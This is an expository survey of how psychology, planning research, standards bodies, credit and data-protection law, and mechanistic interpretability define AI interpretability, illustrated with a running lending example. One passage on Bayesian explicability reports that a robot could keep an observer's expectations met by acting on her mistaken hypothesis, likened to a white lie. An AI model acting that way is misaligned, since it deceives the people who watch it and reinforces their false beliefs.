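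Approvals alone could never have corrected the officer's old rule. The refusal at (3,1) corrected it at once, and also corrected her about (2,1), since she assumes that a lower income can't help. If she now saw the lender approve an applicant at (4,1), she would be right about all 12 cases. Two well-chosen examples would have taken her from 10 correct cases to 12 without anyone showing her the formula. She might still not know that the lender adds up points, and if the lender introduced a fifth income band, she would have no sure way to extend her rule to it.

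### How practitioners compare mental models

People who build models also describe interpretability in terms of expectations, but their expectations are harder to score. Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies in banking, healthcare, social media and other industries. One of them, a head of machine learning, said her team could express many users' expectations as constraints on how an input may affect the output. She could then guarantee, for instance, that a better grade average or a better score on the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, would never count against anyone. She thought this guarantee would make users trust the model more and feel they understood it better.

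When a person and a model disagree, either can be wrong. The head of a consulting firm told Hong and colleagues that most of his clients' expectations would prove true, but that some were "superstitions", folk wisdom with no basis in fact. Practitioners had to judge whether a mismatch came from a flaw in the model or in somebody's mental model, so their own mental models influenced how they responded. Another interviewee said that interpretability is also very important when people and models disagree. If a model predicts better than the experts but nobody can explain why, the experts can't improve their own predictions.

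Anyone measuring agreement should record the person's expectation before showing them the system's decision. A doctor described the same precaution in his organisation, where a person always reads the case before the computer gives its recommendation, so that it can't bias the reader. If the loan officer saw the lender's decision before giving her own expectation, she might defer to it, and a high agreement score would show nothing about her mental model.

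Hong and colleagues conclude that practitioners see interpretability as more than matching a model to one person's mental model. Data scientists also compare their own understanding with that of domain experts, product managers, auditors and end users, and repeat this as the model and its uses change. Hong and colleagues say this challenges definitions that reduce interpretability to a fixed measurement of one person's interaction with a model. In the lending example, the officer, an auditor and an applicant would each have a different score, and every score would be out of date once the lender retrained its model.

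This makes the mental-model definition harder to apply but doesn't refute it, because the definition already makes interpretability relative to a person. The interviews are also limited as evidence about users. Hong and colleagues found their interviewees through acquaintances and referrals, and most were data scientists, who could report only secondhand what their users were thinking.

### Shared mental models in medical teams

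Medical researchers study a similar problem among people. Each member of an operating team has a mental model of the task, and the shared mental model is the part they all have in common. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2021) start from this research in *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence*. They point out that each pair in a team of three may share something even if nothing is common to all three. In a study they describe, nurses, anaesthetists and surgeons sorted cards to show what order tasks should happen in and who was responsible for each, so that researchers could look for dangerous misunderstandings.

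Some mismatches do more harm than others, but a plain count of agreements ignores the difference. If two people each believe that the other is responsible for a critical task, nobody does it. That is usually worse than both doing it because each believes the task is his own. The officer's old mistakes would have encouraged people in bands 2 and 3 to make hopeless applications. Her count then improved from 10 to 11, but her new mistake would discourage a person in band 4 who would have got the loan. Merry and colleagues add that complete overlap between team members may be neither necessary nor best, so the highest possible score isn't always the right target.

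Merry and colleagues propose treating an AI system as another member of the team, whose workings the other members need to know about. They define a good explanation as an accurate expression of a model, in language its audience can understand, that helps to achieve a purpose. An expression is accurate if it would let someone reproduce the model's results, and a model is explainable if someone can create a good explanation of it. Although they start from mental models, they base their definition on explanation and its purpose, audience and language, rather than on overlap with a person's mental model.

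One of their examples is a set of charts in the New Zealand Primary Care Handbook that show a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease by age, sex, blood pressure, smoking and other factors. The charts give the risk only in bands, such as 2.5–5%, but they are accurate at that level of detail. A family doctor and a patient can read them together without seeing an equation. The lender could likewise give its officer a table of the 12 decisions. By this standard, the table accurately expresses the model, but what the officer told the applicant at (3,1) does not, because nobody could reproduce the other decisions from it.

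Merry and colleagues criticise earlier definitions for leaving "understandable" undefined, but then use the word in their own without defining it. An agreement score could supply the missing definition. If the officer studies the table, puts it away and then predicts the model's decisions correctly, the table was understandable to her for that purpose. The explanation would then be the means, and agreement would be the test of whether it worked. This reconciles the two kinds of definition wherever somebody gives an explanation, but it doesn't cover cases where a machine's behaviour alone produces agreement, which are common in robotics.

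### Behaviour that an observer expects

A self-driving car may be able to change lanes in a few sharp, precisely calculated moves. These may be the best moves for a car with excellent sensors, but a passenger who assumes that the car has her own driving ability will think them reckless. The car could explain its moves, but people may not have attention to spare for an explanation in a critical moment, and some robots cannot communicate one. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) therefore has the car plan moves that a passenger would expect.

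Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues (2019) reviewed 32 papers on robots and similar agents in *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues*. They list teamwork as one of four reasons to research explainability, because people who work with a robot need to share mental models with it and predict what it will do.

In this field, a plan is a sequence of actions that takes an agent from its starting state to a goal. The observer has a mental model of the agent, from which she forms expectations about its plan. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, separate three measures that researchers had often confused:

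- *Explicability* is how close a plan comes to what the observer expects, given a goal that she knows. The agent chooses the plan that minimises δ(plan, expected plan), where δ is some measure of distance.
- *Legibility* is how clearly behaviour reveals the goal. The agent chooses its first steps to maximise P(true goal | behaviour so far), which is the probability that the observer gives to the true goal after seeing those steps.
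- *Predictability* is how well the observer can anticipate what comes next. The agent chooses its first steps to maximise P(rest of the plan | behaviour so far).

Explicability is the closest to the officer's agreement score, since both compare what a system does with what a person expected. The same behaviour can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose a robot is crossing a grid towards a goal that the observer knows. If several routes are equally short, all of them are explicable, but she can't predict which one the robot will take. If the robot begins with an odd move that leaves only one way to finish, the rest of its route becomes predictable, although the route as a whole is not what she expected. If she doesn't know which of three objects the robot is heading for, a first move that rules out the other two is legible.

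Kulkarni and colleagues give the agent a combined objective. It should choose the plan that minimises

cost of the plan + δ(plan, expected plan).

The cost has to be there because the observer may expect something that the robot can't do or that would be far too expensive. For δ, they combine three distances. The simplest compares the sets of actions, *A* and *B*, that two plans contain:

distance = 1 − |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

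The first distance is 1 minus a fraction, which is the number of distinct actions that the plans share divided by the number that appear in either. This measure ignores order, which can matter a great deal. If one car signals and then edges left three times, and another edges left three times and then signals, both plans contain the same two distinct actions, so the distance between them is 1 − 2/2 = 0. A second distance compares the state of the world after each step. It separates these plans after one action, when the first car is signalling and the second is edging left without a signal. The third compares causal links, in which one action brings about a condition that the next action needs.

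To learn how these distances relate to human judgement, Kulkarni and colleagues showed simulations of 40 driving plans to 20 people with driving licences, who marked each action as explicable or not. A plan's score was the proportion of its actions marked explicable. The drivers also answered eight questions about how the car should behave, and the researchers built the expected behaviour from the majority's answers. For example, all 20 wanted the car to signal before changing lanes.

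The researchers then tested their planner on 13 problems with ten people. The explicable plans scored higher than the most efficient plans on all 13, though they were less efficient on seven. In a second experiment, the most efficient plan for a delivery robot was to carry drinks and electronic devices on the same tray. The explicable plan took more trips because it kept them separate, so that no drink could spill on a device. Nine people rated the plans for eight such problems and gave the explicable ones higher scores.

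These experiments show that a planner can use a mental model to produce behaviour that people find more sensible. But the mental model of driving came from majority votes, so it may not match any one person's. Chakraborti and colleagues question how useful a mental model learned from a crowd can be when a robot works with one individual, since people may have vastly different expectations about a task. Expectations about movement through space are easier to model, because it is reasonable to assume that people expect short paths.

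### When the observer may not understand the agent

The three measures also rest on conflicting assumptions. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) points out that legibility assumes an observer with several hypotheses about the agent, one of which is true. Explicability and predictability assume that the observer has only one hypothesis, and predictability also assumes that it is correct. A robot that has to account for all three measures can't make all of these assumptions at once.

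Sreedharan and colleagues replace them with a single account of how the observer reasons. The observer first gives each hypothesis about the agent a probability, called its prior. After watching the agent, she updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule. She multiplies each prior by the hypothesis's likelihood, which is how probable the agent's behaviour would be if the hypothesis were true, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

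They also add a hypothesis, M0, which amounts to "I do not understand this agent". The observer may never have known much about the robot, or it may have broken down. Under M0, every possible behaviour has the same small likelihood, as if the robot were moving at random. All three measures then come from the same set of probabilities:

- Explicability is the total probability of all the hypotheses other than M0, or 1 − P(M0 | behaviour so far).
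- Legibility is the total probability of the hypotheses, other than M0, that have the agent's goal right.
- Predictability is the probability that the observer gives to the way the agent will actually finish, averaged over her hypotheses according to how probable she thinks each one is.

Suppose an office robot is going to fetch coffee, and a manager thinks it might be fetching coffee or mail. She assigns a prior of 0.45 to each and the remaining 0.10 to M0. The robot can take path A, a fairly direct route, or path B, a long detour that a robot fetching mail would rarely take.

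| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood if fetching coffee | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Likelihood if fetching mail | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Likelihood under M0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| P(coffee) if we leave out M0 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| P(coffee) with M0 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Explicability | 0.98 | 0.65 |

Without M0, the priors for coffee and mail are equal and cancel out. The probability of coffee is then 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83 for path A and 0.02/(0.02 + 0.001) = 0.95 for path B, so by the older definition of legibility the robot should take path B, the detour. A robot fetching coffee would almost never go that way, but the definition depends only on the ratio of the two likelihoods, and a robot fetching mail would take the detour even more rarely.

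With M0 included, we multiply each likelihood by its prior. Path A gives 0.225 for coffee, 0.045 for mail and 0.005 for M0, so the probability of coffee is 0.225/0.275 = 0.82. For path B the products are 0.009, 0.00045 and 0.005, and the probability of coffee falls to 0.009/0.01445 = 0.62. Most of the rest, 0.35, goes to M0, the possibility that the manager doesn't understand the robot. Path A is therefore now the better signal. With these likelihoods, this happens once her prior for M0 exceeds about 3%.

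The older distance measure is a special case. Suppose the observer has only one hypothesis besides M0, and expects the agent to prefer lower-cost plans but not always to find the lowest-cost one. A common formula makes the likelihood of a plan proportional to *e*^(−β × extra cost), where extra cost is how much more the plan costs than the best plan, and β is how strongly she expects the agent to prefer lower-cost plans. If β is 1, a plan that costs two units more than the best one is about 0.14 times as likely. Explicability then falls as a plan gets further from what she expected, as in the earlier work. If β is 0, all plans are equally likely, as they are under M0.

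The Bayesian account also makes predictions that a distance alone does not. Probabilities must add up to 1, so each additional good plan lowers the probability of the plan the agent chose. A detour should therefore surprise people more if the robot had many better routes. Sreedharan and colleagues tested this and two other predictions on participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

To test the first prediction, each participant saw two nearly identical maps with the robot's route drawn on them, one of which allowed more routes to the goal, and rated their surprise from 0 to 10. The analysis included only the 22 of 34 participants who had said they expected a straight line. Average surprise was 8.2 on the map with more routes and 7.6 on the other (p = 0.04). The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is small and only just passes the usual threshold for significance, and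 about a third of the participants had been excluded.

The second prediction was that a path would be equally explicable whether it fitted one goal or two, as long as the total probability of the familiar hypotheses stayed the same. One group saw a path that could lead to either coffee or mail, and another saw a path that could lead only to coffee. Both paths had a calculated explicability of 0.99. On a seven-point scale of surprise, the 32 people who remained in the first group averaged 2.2 and the 31 in the second averaged 1.9 (p = 0.4). Sreedharan and colleagues take this as agreeing with their hypothesis, but the support is weak because a modest difference could easily go undetected in groups of about 30.

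The third experiment tested the reversal in the coffee example and gave a much clearer result. Participants read that the robot might be fetching coffee or mail, but might also have other tasks. The maps included a plant and a rubbish bin that the instructions never mentioned. One group saw a roundabout path from which the robot could no longer reach the mail. By the older definition, this path was strong evidence for coffee, but 27 of 30 people answered that the robot was fetching neither coffee nor mail. In the other group, which saw a path that made sense for coffee, 28 of 31 identified the goal correctly.

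An agent therefore can't rely on odd behaviour to reveal its purpose if people think it may have purposes they don't know about. The experiment doesn't show how often people think this without prompting, because the instructions suggested it. It also doesn't distinguish participants who thought the robot was behaving senselessly from those who thought it was heading for the plant or the bin.

M0 also covers how the officer responds when her rule fails, which her agreement score doesn't measure. When she first saw the lender refuse an applicant at (3,1), contrary to her old rule, she could have revised the rule, or concluded that she didn't understand the model and stopped relying on her predictions. Two officers with the same rule and the same score might respond differently, and the one who knew that her rule might fail would be safer to work with.

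Legibility and predictability require the observer's conclusion to be true, while explicability requires only that she can fit the behaviour to some hypothesis other than M0, true or not. Sreedharan and colleagues note that a robot could stay perfectly explicable by always acting as she would expect under one of her mistaken hypotheses, which would strengthen her mistake. They compare this to a white lie. They also suggest a milder version, in which the robot chooses, from the plans that are best by its own standards, the one closest to her expectations.

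Without changing any decisions, a lender could achieve the same effect just by sending applicants in bands 2 and 3 with one missed payment to another desk. The officer would then see ten kinds of applicant, and her old rule would be correct for all of them.

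## Definitions in psychology, standards, law and mechanistic interpretability

An officer who saw only those ten kinds of applicant would predict every decision correctly and still be wrong about the model. Her manager might not mind, as long as she handles her own cases well. But an engineer who had to repair the model could not rely on her rule, and an applicant at the other desk would learn nothing useful from it. Psychologists, standards bodies, lawmakers and mechanistic interpretability researchers define interpretability differently because they have different people in mind.

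### Psychology: what an output means to a decision-maker

Broniatowski wrote *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and standards. The paper starts from fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store the same information in several forms at once. A verbatim representation keeps the details, such as an exact number, while a gist keeps the essential meaning, often as a simple category such as "some" or "none". When making decisions, people prefer the least precise form that still makes a distinction they care about.

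Forming a gist takes background knowledge, so a gist is more than a rounded number. Suppose several models each sort cases into two equally common classes. A computer scientist sees that one model is right 52.4% of the time and concludes that it has essentially no accuracy, since flipping a coin would get 50%. Another is right only 26.7% of the time, but she knows that reversing its answers would make it right 73.3% of the time, so her gist is that this model has some accuracy. A novice who only compared the percentages would rank it last.

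Broniatowski uses this theory to distinguish interpretability from explainability, which many researchers treat as synonyms. A system is interpretable if a person can derive meaning from its output for a particular use. It is explainable if someone can describe the mechanism that produced the output. In one example, a model recommends that a doctor not prescribe antibiotics for a throat infection. The explanation is that the model multiplied each of the patient's symptoms by a coefficient and added the results to get a 5–10% chance that the illness is bacterial. The interpretation is that antibiotics almost certainly won't help, may have unpleasant side effects, and could harm other people by promoting resistance. An expert might understand all this and still prescribe antibiotics, on the principle that it is better to be safe than sorry.

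Broniatowski treats an interpretation as a gist. He uses "verbatim" for a detailed record of the stimulus itself, such as a model's raw output, and for the rote processes that algorithms follow. An explanation describes how the output came about, and he says it is closer to verbatim than an interpretation is, but not necessarily verbatim. When the loan officer looks at the applicant at (3,1), she might have three things in mind: "the score is 3" (verbatim), "income gave him six points and the missed payment took off three" (an explanation), and "too risky for us" (a gist). Broniatowski later blurs the line between explanation and verbatim when he calls rule lists and other simplified models "truly verbatim" because they supply a rule without any insight into the mechanism. Most machine-learning researchers would call these models explanations.

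According to fuzzy-trace theory, people form the gist alongside the detailed representation and don't derive it from the details. This conflicts with the accounts of Palacio and colleagues and of Erasmus and colleagues, in which interpretation starts from an explanation. If the theory is right, the lender could explain its formula more fully without making a refusal more meaningful to the applicant. Broniatowski cites many experiments on how people remember and decide, but he says that the data bearing directly on his distinction between interpretation and explanation are preliminary. The theory is therefore better supported as an account of human decisions than as a guide to machine-learning tools.

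His distinction also differs from the division between the two families of definition. He associates mental models with explanation, since a person uses one to represent causes and effects. An officer who had memorized the lender's formula would have a perfect mental model of it, but she might not know what a score of 3 means for the bank if nobody had told her how often people with that score fail to repay. Conversely, a driver who sees the "check engine" light has the interpretation without the explanation if she knows that she should take the car to a mechanic but has no idea that its computer has detected irregular fuel flow.

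Different fields can label the same model differently. Broniatowski notes that linear models and similar "white-box" models seem to fit Rudin's definition of interpretability, but he classes them as explainable because people can follow how they work. He doubts that this makes them interpretable to anyone without the right training. He applies this distinction to a graph showing that asthma lowers the predicted risk for pneumonia patients. The graph helps a data scientist debug the model or a doctor decide whether to trust it, but it may not help the doctor decide how to treat a patient. It also helps only people who know enough medicine to find the result suspicious.

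This account makes interpretability depend on the user even more than the other accounts do. People differ in how well they handle numbers and how much they enjoy mental effort, and experts rely on gists more than novices do. Broniatowski concludes that no single measure of interpretability can apply to everyone, but that researchers might define one relative to the skills and traits of an expected audience.

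### Standards: shared words for suppliers and auditors

NIST used Broniatowski's distinction in its AI Risk Management Framework, which offers guidance to organisations that build or use AI. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as the meaning of their output "in the context of their designed functional purposes". NIST adds that transparency can answer what happened in the system, explainability how the system made a decision, and interpretability why it made the decision and what the decision means to the user.

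An earlier draft, from October 2021, came closer to the explanation-centred definition (NIST, 2021). It grouped these properties under people's "mental representations of models" and described explainability as whether people can easily understand how a model operates. The 2023 wording requires only a representation of the mechanisms, so a printout of a million weights might qualify. NIST also recommends descriptions that suit the user's role, knowledge and skill, but as advice on managing risk and no longer as part of the definition. NIST is revising the framework, so the wording may change again.

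*Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022), the joint vocabulary of the two main international standards bodies, defines a system as explainable if it can convey the main factors behind its results in terms that people understand. ITI (2022), an American trade association for technology companies, repeats this definition and adds that explainability is meant to answer the question "why", without arguing that the decision was the best one.

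NIST therefore assigns "why" to interpretability, while ISO assigns it to explainability. Suppose an auditor asks a lender to show that its model is explainable. Under NIST's definition, the lender could hand over the formula. Under ISO's, it could say that income and missed payments were the important factors. NIST's distinction between mechanism and meaning is also hard to apply to answers to "why", because an answer such as "Because you missed a payment" tells the applicant something about both the mechanism and what the refusal means for him.

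ISO/IEC 22989 has separate clauses on explainability and predictability, but none on interpretability. A system is predictable, in the standard's sense, if people can make reliable assumptions about its output. The standard therefore contains something close to both definitions of interpretability that researchers use, but under other names. The officer's old rule, which was right in 10 of the 12 cases, would be evidence about the lender's predictability, and her sentence to the applicant would be evidence about its explainability.

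In September 2025, ISO and IEC published a more detailed specification, TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*. It describes "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and adopts "explainability" as an umbrella term, defined as the property that enables "a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". This shifts the focus from what a system expresses, as in the earlier standard, to what a particular audience comprehends. A note adds that explainability methods can also help people form their own interpretations. An officer who worked out the trade-off between income and missed payments from a few well-chosen cases would count, even if nobody had explained anything to her.

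A March 2025 draft of ISO/IEC's specification, which defines explainability as the published version does, also defines the other terms. An explanation is the result of *expressing* the reasons for a decision so that people can understand them, and an interpretation is the result of a person *understanding* those reasons, whether from an explanation or from observation. A model has "intrinsic interpretability" if its structure or content represents its decision process intelligibly. The draft says that millions of parameters usually don't do this. This definition is close to Rudin's usage. ISO therefore uses "interpretation" to mean understanding the reasons for a decision, while NIST uses it to mean understanding what the output means for some purpose.

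More troublingly, the draft allows an explanation to express either a rationale, on which the system actually based its decision, or a justification, which would be sufficient for choosing that decision but which the system may not have used. The officer's false statement that the lender turns down anybody who has missed a payment is sufficient for rejecting the applicant at (3,1), so it seems to qualify as a justification and, since he can understand it, as an explanation. The draft also defines "behavioural accuracy" as how well the decisions an explanation leads to agree with the system's actual ones. Her statement does well on this too, since it is right about seven of the eight cases with a missed payment. A buyer who needs to know what the model computes therefore has to ask specifically for a rationale.

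In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt uses "interpretability" to cover how a model functions and how it produced a specific output, both of which NIST would call explainability. He uses "transparency" to cover how people and institutions designed, tested and govern the system. He also reports two kinds of definition of interpretability, one based on understanding the causes of an output and the other on predicting what the model will do.

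Standards bodies have a reason to prefer broad terms, because companies have to use the same documents for credit models, medical scanners and chatbots. But broad terms also mean that a claim of conformity can mean several things, and two suppliers who both call their products explainable may have done quite different work.

### Law: reasons that a person can contest

Legislators start from the person affected by a decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the American Equal Credit Opportunity Act and is quoted by Broniatowski, a lender that turns someone down must disclose its principal reasons and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This rules out the kind of justification that the ISO draft allows, because a factor that the lender did not use can't be a reason. But under the official commentary on Regulation B, a creditor need not describe how or why a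 factor counted against the applicant. The lender could write "missed payments" and "income" to the applicant at (3,1), and he would still not know that a clean record would have been enough.

Recital 71 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Broniatowski cites, mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" and to challenge it. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals are not binding by themselves, so lawyers disputed for years whether the right existed. Article 15(1)(h), which is binding, entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to information about the significance and likely consequences of the processing for them.

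The EU Court of Justice ruled on what that phrase requires in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her personal data to reach its result. The explanation had to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible.

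According to the Court, an agency does not meet this requirement just by handing over a complex mathematical formula or describing every step of the process in detail. The Court suggested that an agency might meet it by telling the person to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. The officer's sentence, "Without the missed payment the score would be 6 and the loan approved," is this kind of explanation. A formula with two inputs might also pass, because anyone who can do the arithmetic can follow it, but a model with several hundred inputs could not be explained that way.

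The Court requires an explanation that the person can understand and that describes what the agency really did, which combines the explanation-centred definition with faithfulness. The ruling does not require that the decision match her expectations or that she be able to predict other decisions. It also leaves difficult cases open. For an applicant at (1,2), the lender would have to describe changes to both income and missed payments, and with hundreds of inputs there may be a great many such combinations to choose from.

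Companies often object that their methods are trade secrets. The Court said that a company must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' rights and decides how much the person may see. Two audiences then have to understand the model, because the authority may need the formula to check that the explanation is accurate, and the applicant needs an explanation he can use.

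The EU's AI Act also has separate provisions for two audiences. Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers, the organisations that use them, can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". This resembles Broniatowski's interpretability, because both concern whether the user can act sensibly on the output. Article 86 lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer whose decision seriously affects them, if the decision was based on the output of a listed high-risk system. The explanations must cover the system's role in the decision-making and the main elements of the decision. The Act does not define interpretation or explanation.

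The Act lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use, so both articles matter to the lender, but the 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, has postponed the high-risk duties. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Article 13 follows these dates. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which had the general starting date of 2 August 2026. But the right it creates covers only high-risk systems, so lawyers could argue about whether an applicant can use it before the rest of the high-risk rules apply. In the meantime, the applicant still has the GDPR if the decision falls under its rules on automated decisions.

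Regulators may want explanations of much more than the model. Mittelstadt describes guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute that lists six kinds of explanation. They cover the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for the system, what data went into it, and what its operators did about fairness, safety and performance, and effects on society. Only the first depends much on understanding the model. The second may be more useful to someone who wants to complain, because it identifies who is responsible.

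### Mechanistic interpretability: algorithms inside networks

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a neural network's weights and internal activity, which algorithm the network has learned. Researchers often compare it to reverse engineering software, where an engineer tries to recover readable source code from a compiled program. The explanation is usually meant for another researcher, who must be able to understand it, as the explanation-centred definition requires. It must also describe the inside of the network correctly, which she can test by changing the network's internal activity.

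Causal abstraction is the best-developed theory of such tests. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Causal Abstraction* as a theoretical foundation for the whole field. Suppose the lender trains a small neural network to imitate its formula, and the network gets all 12 cases right. A researcher suspects that it works out a credit for income and a penalty for missed payments, and then subtracts one from the other. She could test this as follows:

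1. She writes the algorithm down as a series of causes and effects: credit = 2*i*, penalty = 3*m*, score = credit − penalty, and approval if the score is 4 or more.
2. She chooses a mapping from the algorithm to the network. For example, she might guess that a certain group of neurons in the middle layer stores the penalty.
3. She picks two applicants, say (3,1) and (1,0), and works out on paper what the algorithm would do with the first one's credit and the second one's penalty. The score would be 6 − 0 = 6, so it would approve the loan.
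4. She runs the network on (1,0) and records the activity of the chosen neurons. Then she runs it on (3,1), but overwrites those neurons with the recorded activity.
5. She checks whether the network now approves the loan, as the algorithm predicts, and repeats the procedure with other pairs. The share of pairs on which the two agree is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

The pair in step 3 is a good test because the network rejects both applicants without the swap, so an approval after the swap can't be a repeat of its output for either one. If the predictions hold for every pair, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that it leaves out most of the detail but correctly describes what happens when someone intervenes on the penalty.

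Like the officer's agreement score, the result means little without a baseline. The 12 cases form 144 ordered pairs (including each case paired with itself), and swapping the penalty changes the algorithm's decision in only 48 of them. If the researcher picked neurons that had no effect on the output, the network would still agree with the algorithm on the other 96 pairs, or 67%.

The test can distinguish between networks that behave identically. A network might get all 12 cases right by memorising the four that the lender approves, without computing a penalty. Comparing its decisions with the formula's would not reveal this, but the swaps probably would. The researcher might find no group of neurons that carries the penalty from one applicant to another.

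However, causal abstraction only tests whether a description is true of the network, not how easy it is to understand. The researcher could have written that the network computes the lowest income band an applicant needs, 2 + 1.5*m*, and compares it with his actual band. Since the penalty and the required band can each be calculated from the other, both algorithms make the same prediction for every swap of those neurons. She can therefore choose the one that the loan officer would find more natural.

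### The objection from flexible mappings

Networks rarely store a quantity in a separate group of neurons. It may be spread over a whole layer, so researchers search for the mapping computationally. A widely used method, distributed alignment search, looks for directions in the layer's activity that behave like the variable in the algorithm. This method limits the mapping to a rotation, which is linear, although the general theory also allows nonlinear mappings.

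In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without that limit, and under assumptions they consider reasonable, a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any neural network to any algorithm. In the lender's network, this could happen if the middle layer responds a little differently to each of the 12 cases, and if one pattern of activity in that layer leads to approval and another to rejection. A powerful mapping can then read off which applicant the network has received, calculate the penalty itself, carry out the swap, and write back a pattern that produces the required decision. The researcher would get a perfect score even if the network never calculated a penalty, because the mapping did so.

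They also tested this on language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary, the person who isn't giving the drink. The models had random weights, so they had learned nothing and couldn't do the task. With flexible mappings, they still reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy for an algorithm that solves it. A perfect score therefore doesn't by itself show that a network uses the algorithm.

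A similar problem arises in philosophical debates about what it means for a physical object to compute something. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that almost any object, such as a rock, implements every simple computation if we can pair its physical states with the computation's states however we like. A common reply was that the pairing must also hold for states that the object could have been in but wasn't. Interventions put a network into such states, so causal abstraction seemed to meet this requirement. Sutter and colleagues showed that interventions are not enough if the mapping can be as complicated as we like.

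One reply is to allow only simple mappings. Linear mappings fit the hypothesis that networks represent concepts as directions in their activity. There is good evidence for this hypothesis in language models, though it does not hold everywhere. A researcher who allows only linear mappings will miss anything a network stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues accept that causal abstraction is informative when researchers add assumptions about how networks encode information, but they see no principled way to balance a mapping's complexity against its score.

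*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects the question to prediction and generalization. On this approach, researchers should care whether a match found in some cases lets them predict the network's behaviour in others. A mapping that had merely memorised the right patterns for 12 kinds of applicant would be useless if the lender added a fifth income band. New cases that closely resemble the old ones would be a weak test, because a flexible mapping can learn to handle those too. Fitting the same mapping to an untrained network would also help. If it scores just as well there, its score on the trained network is no evidence of what that network has learned.

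The explanation-centred definition suggests a further reason to prefer simple mappings. The researcher's explanation consists of both the algorithm and the mapping, because the mapping is what connects the algorithm to this network. If the mapping is itself a large neural network that nobody understands, part of her explanation is as opaque as the network she set out to explain. The mapping would therefore need to be simple enough for the intended reader to follow. This limit is imprecise, but it doesn't depend on how networks happen to store information.

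### What should count as mechanistic

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw on the philosophy of science to distinguish mechanistic interpretability from other fields. They require its explanations to be about the model itself, refer to things that really exist inside it, describe how one step causes the next, and make claims that could prove false. The officer's sentence about the missed payment is not mechanistic by this standard. It is true and anyone could check it, but it describes only how the output would change, not how the model arrives at it. In companion work, Ayonrinde and Jaburi also propose virtues by which to judge mechanistic explanations.

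Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that trained networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract. They conjecture that people are capable of understanding these explanations, and regard this "principle of explanatory optimism" as a precondition for the field's success. The principle may fail for some networks. An algorithm with a million interacting steps could pass every test of causal abstraction, but the network it describes would still not be interpretable under the explanation-centred definition, because nobody could understand the explanation.

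Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argues against giving mechanisms special status. In *EIS II*, part of a series on interpretability for engineers, he recalls proposing that an interpretability tool is any method by which "something novel about a system can be better predicted or described". This definition would include measuring accuracy on a test set, finding an input that makes the model fail, and noticing a bias in the training data. He then set the definition aside because he thinks engineers should judge all such methods by whether they help build better systems. He quotes Krishnan's argument that people who focus on interpretability mistake one possible solution for the problem.

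Casper illustrates this with a parable about Google's image software, which really did label black people as gorillas. Alice, an expert in mechanistic interpretability, finds the neurons that seem responsible, but her account is slightly wrong, and a repair based on it makes the model label gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contain few black people and suggests adding more, which mostly solves the problem. Casper made up both outcomes, so the parable shows that a mechanistic approach can be worse, but not how often it is. A reader pointed out that Google's actual remedy, at least as of 2018, was to stop labelling anything as a gorilla.

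Casper's broad definition does not mention a person who has to understand anything. When another reader asked him for examples of alignment research (in the usual sense of giving AI systems human values) that would not count as interpretability, he replied that there were not many. An engineer can accept this definition because she only needs the system to work, but test results alone would not give a refused applicant anything to contest.

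| Field | Definition | Who must understand | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (Broniatowski) | Interpretability: a person can derive meaning from an output for a particular use. Explainability: someone can describe the mechanism behind it. | The person making a decision; for the mechanism, usually a technical expert | The person grasps the gist and decides in line with her goals and values |
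| American risk guidance (NIST) | Interpretability: the meaning of the output, given the system's purpose. Explainability: a representation of its mechanisms. | People who operate, oversee or use the system | They can say how and why the system made a decision, and what it means for them |
| International standards (ISO/IEC TS 6254) | Explainability, as an umbrella term: a given audience can comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour | Whichever audience the organisation names | That audience comprehends the reasons, with or without an explicit explanation |
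| American credit law (Regulation B) | No definition of interpretability; lenders must give accurate principal reasons for a refusal | The applicant | The notice names the factors that the lender actually used |
| EU data protection law (GDPR, C-203/22) | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" | The person subject to the decision; in disputes over secrecy, also an authority or court | She understands which procedure and principles the company applied to her data, and can contest the result |
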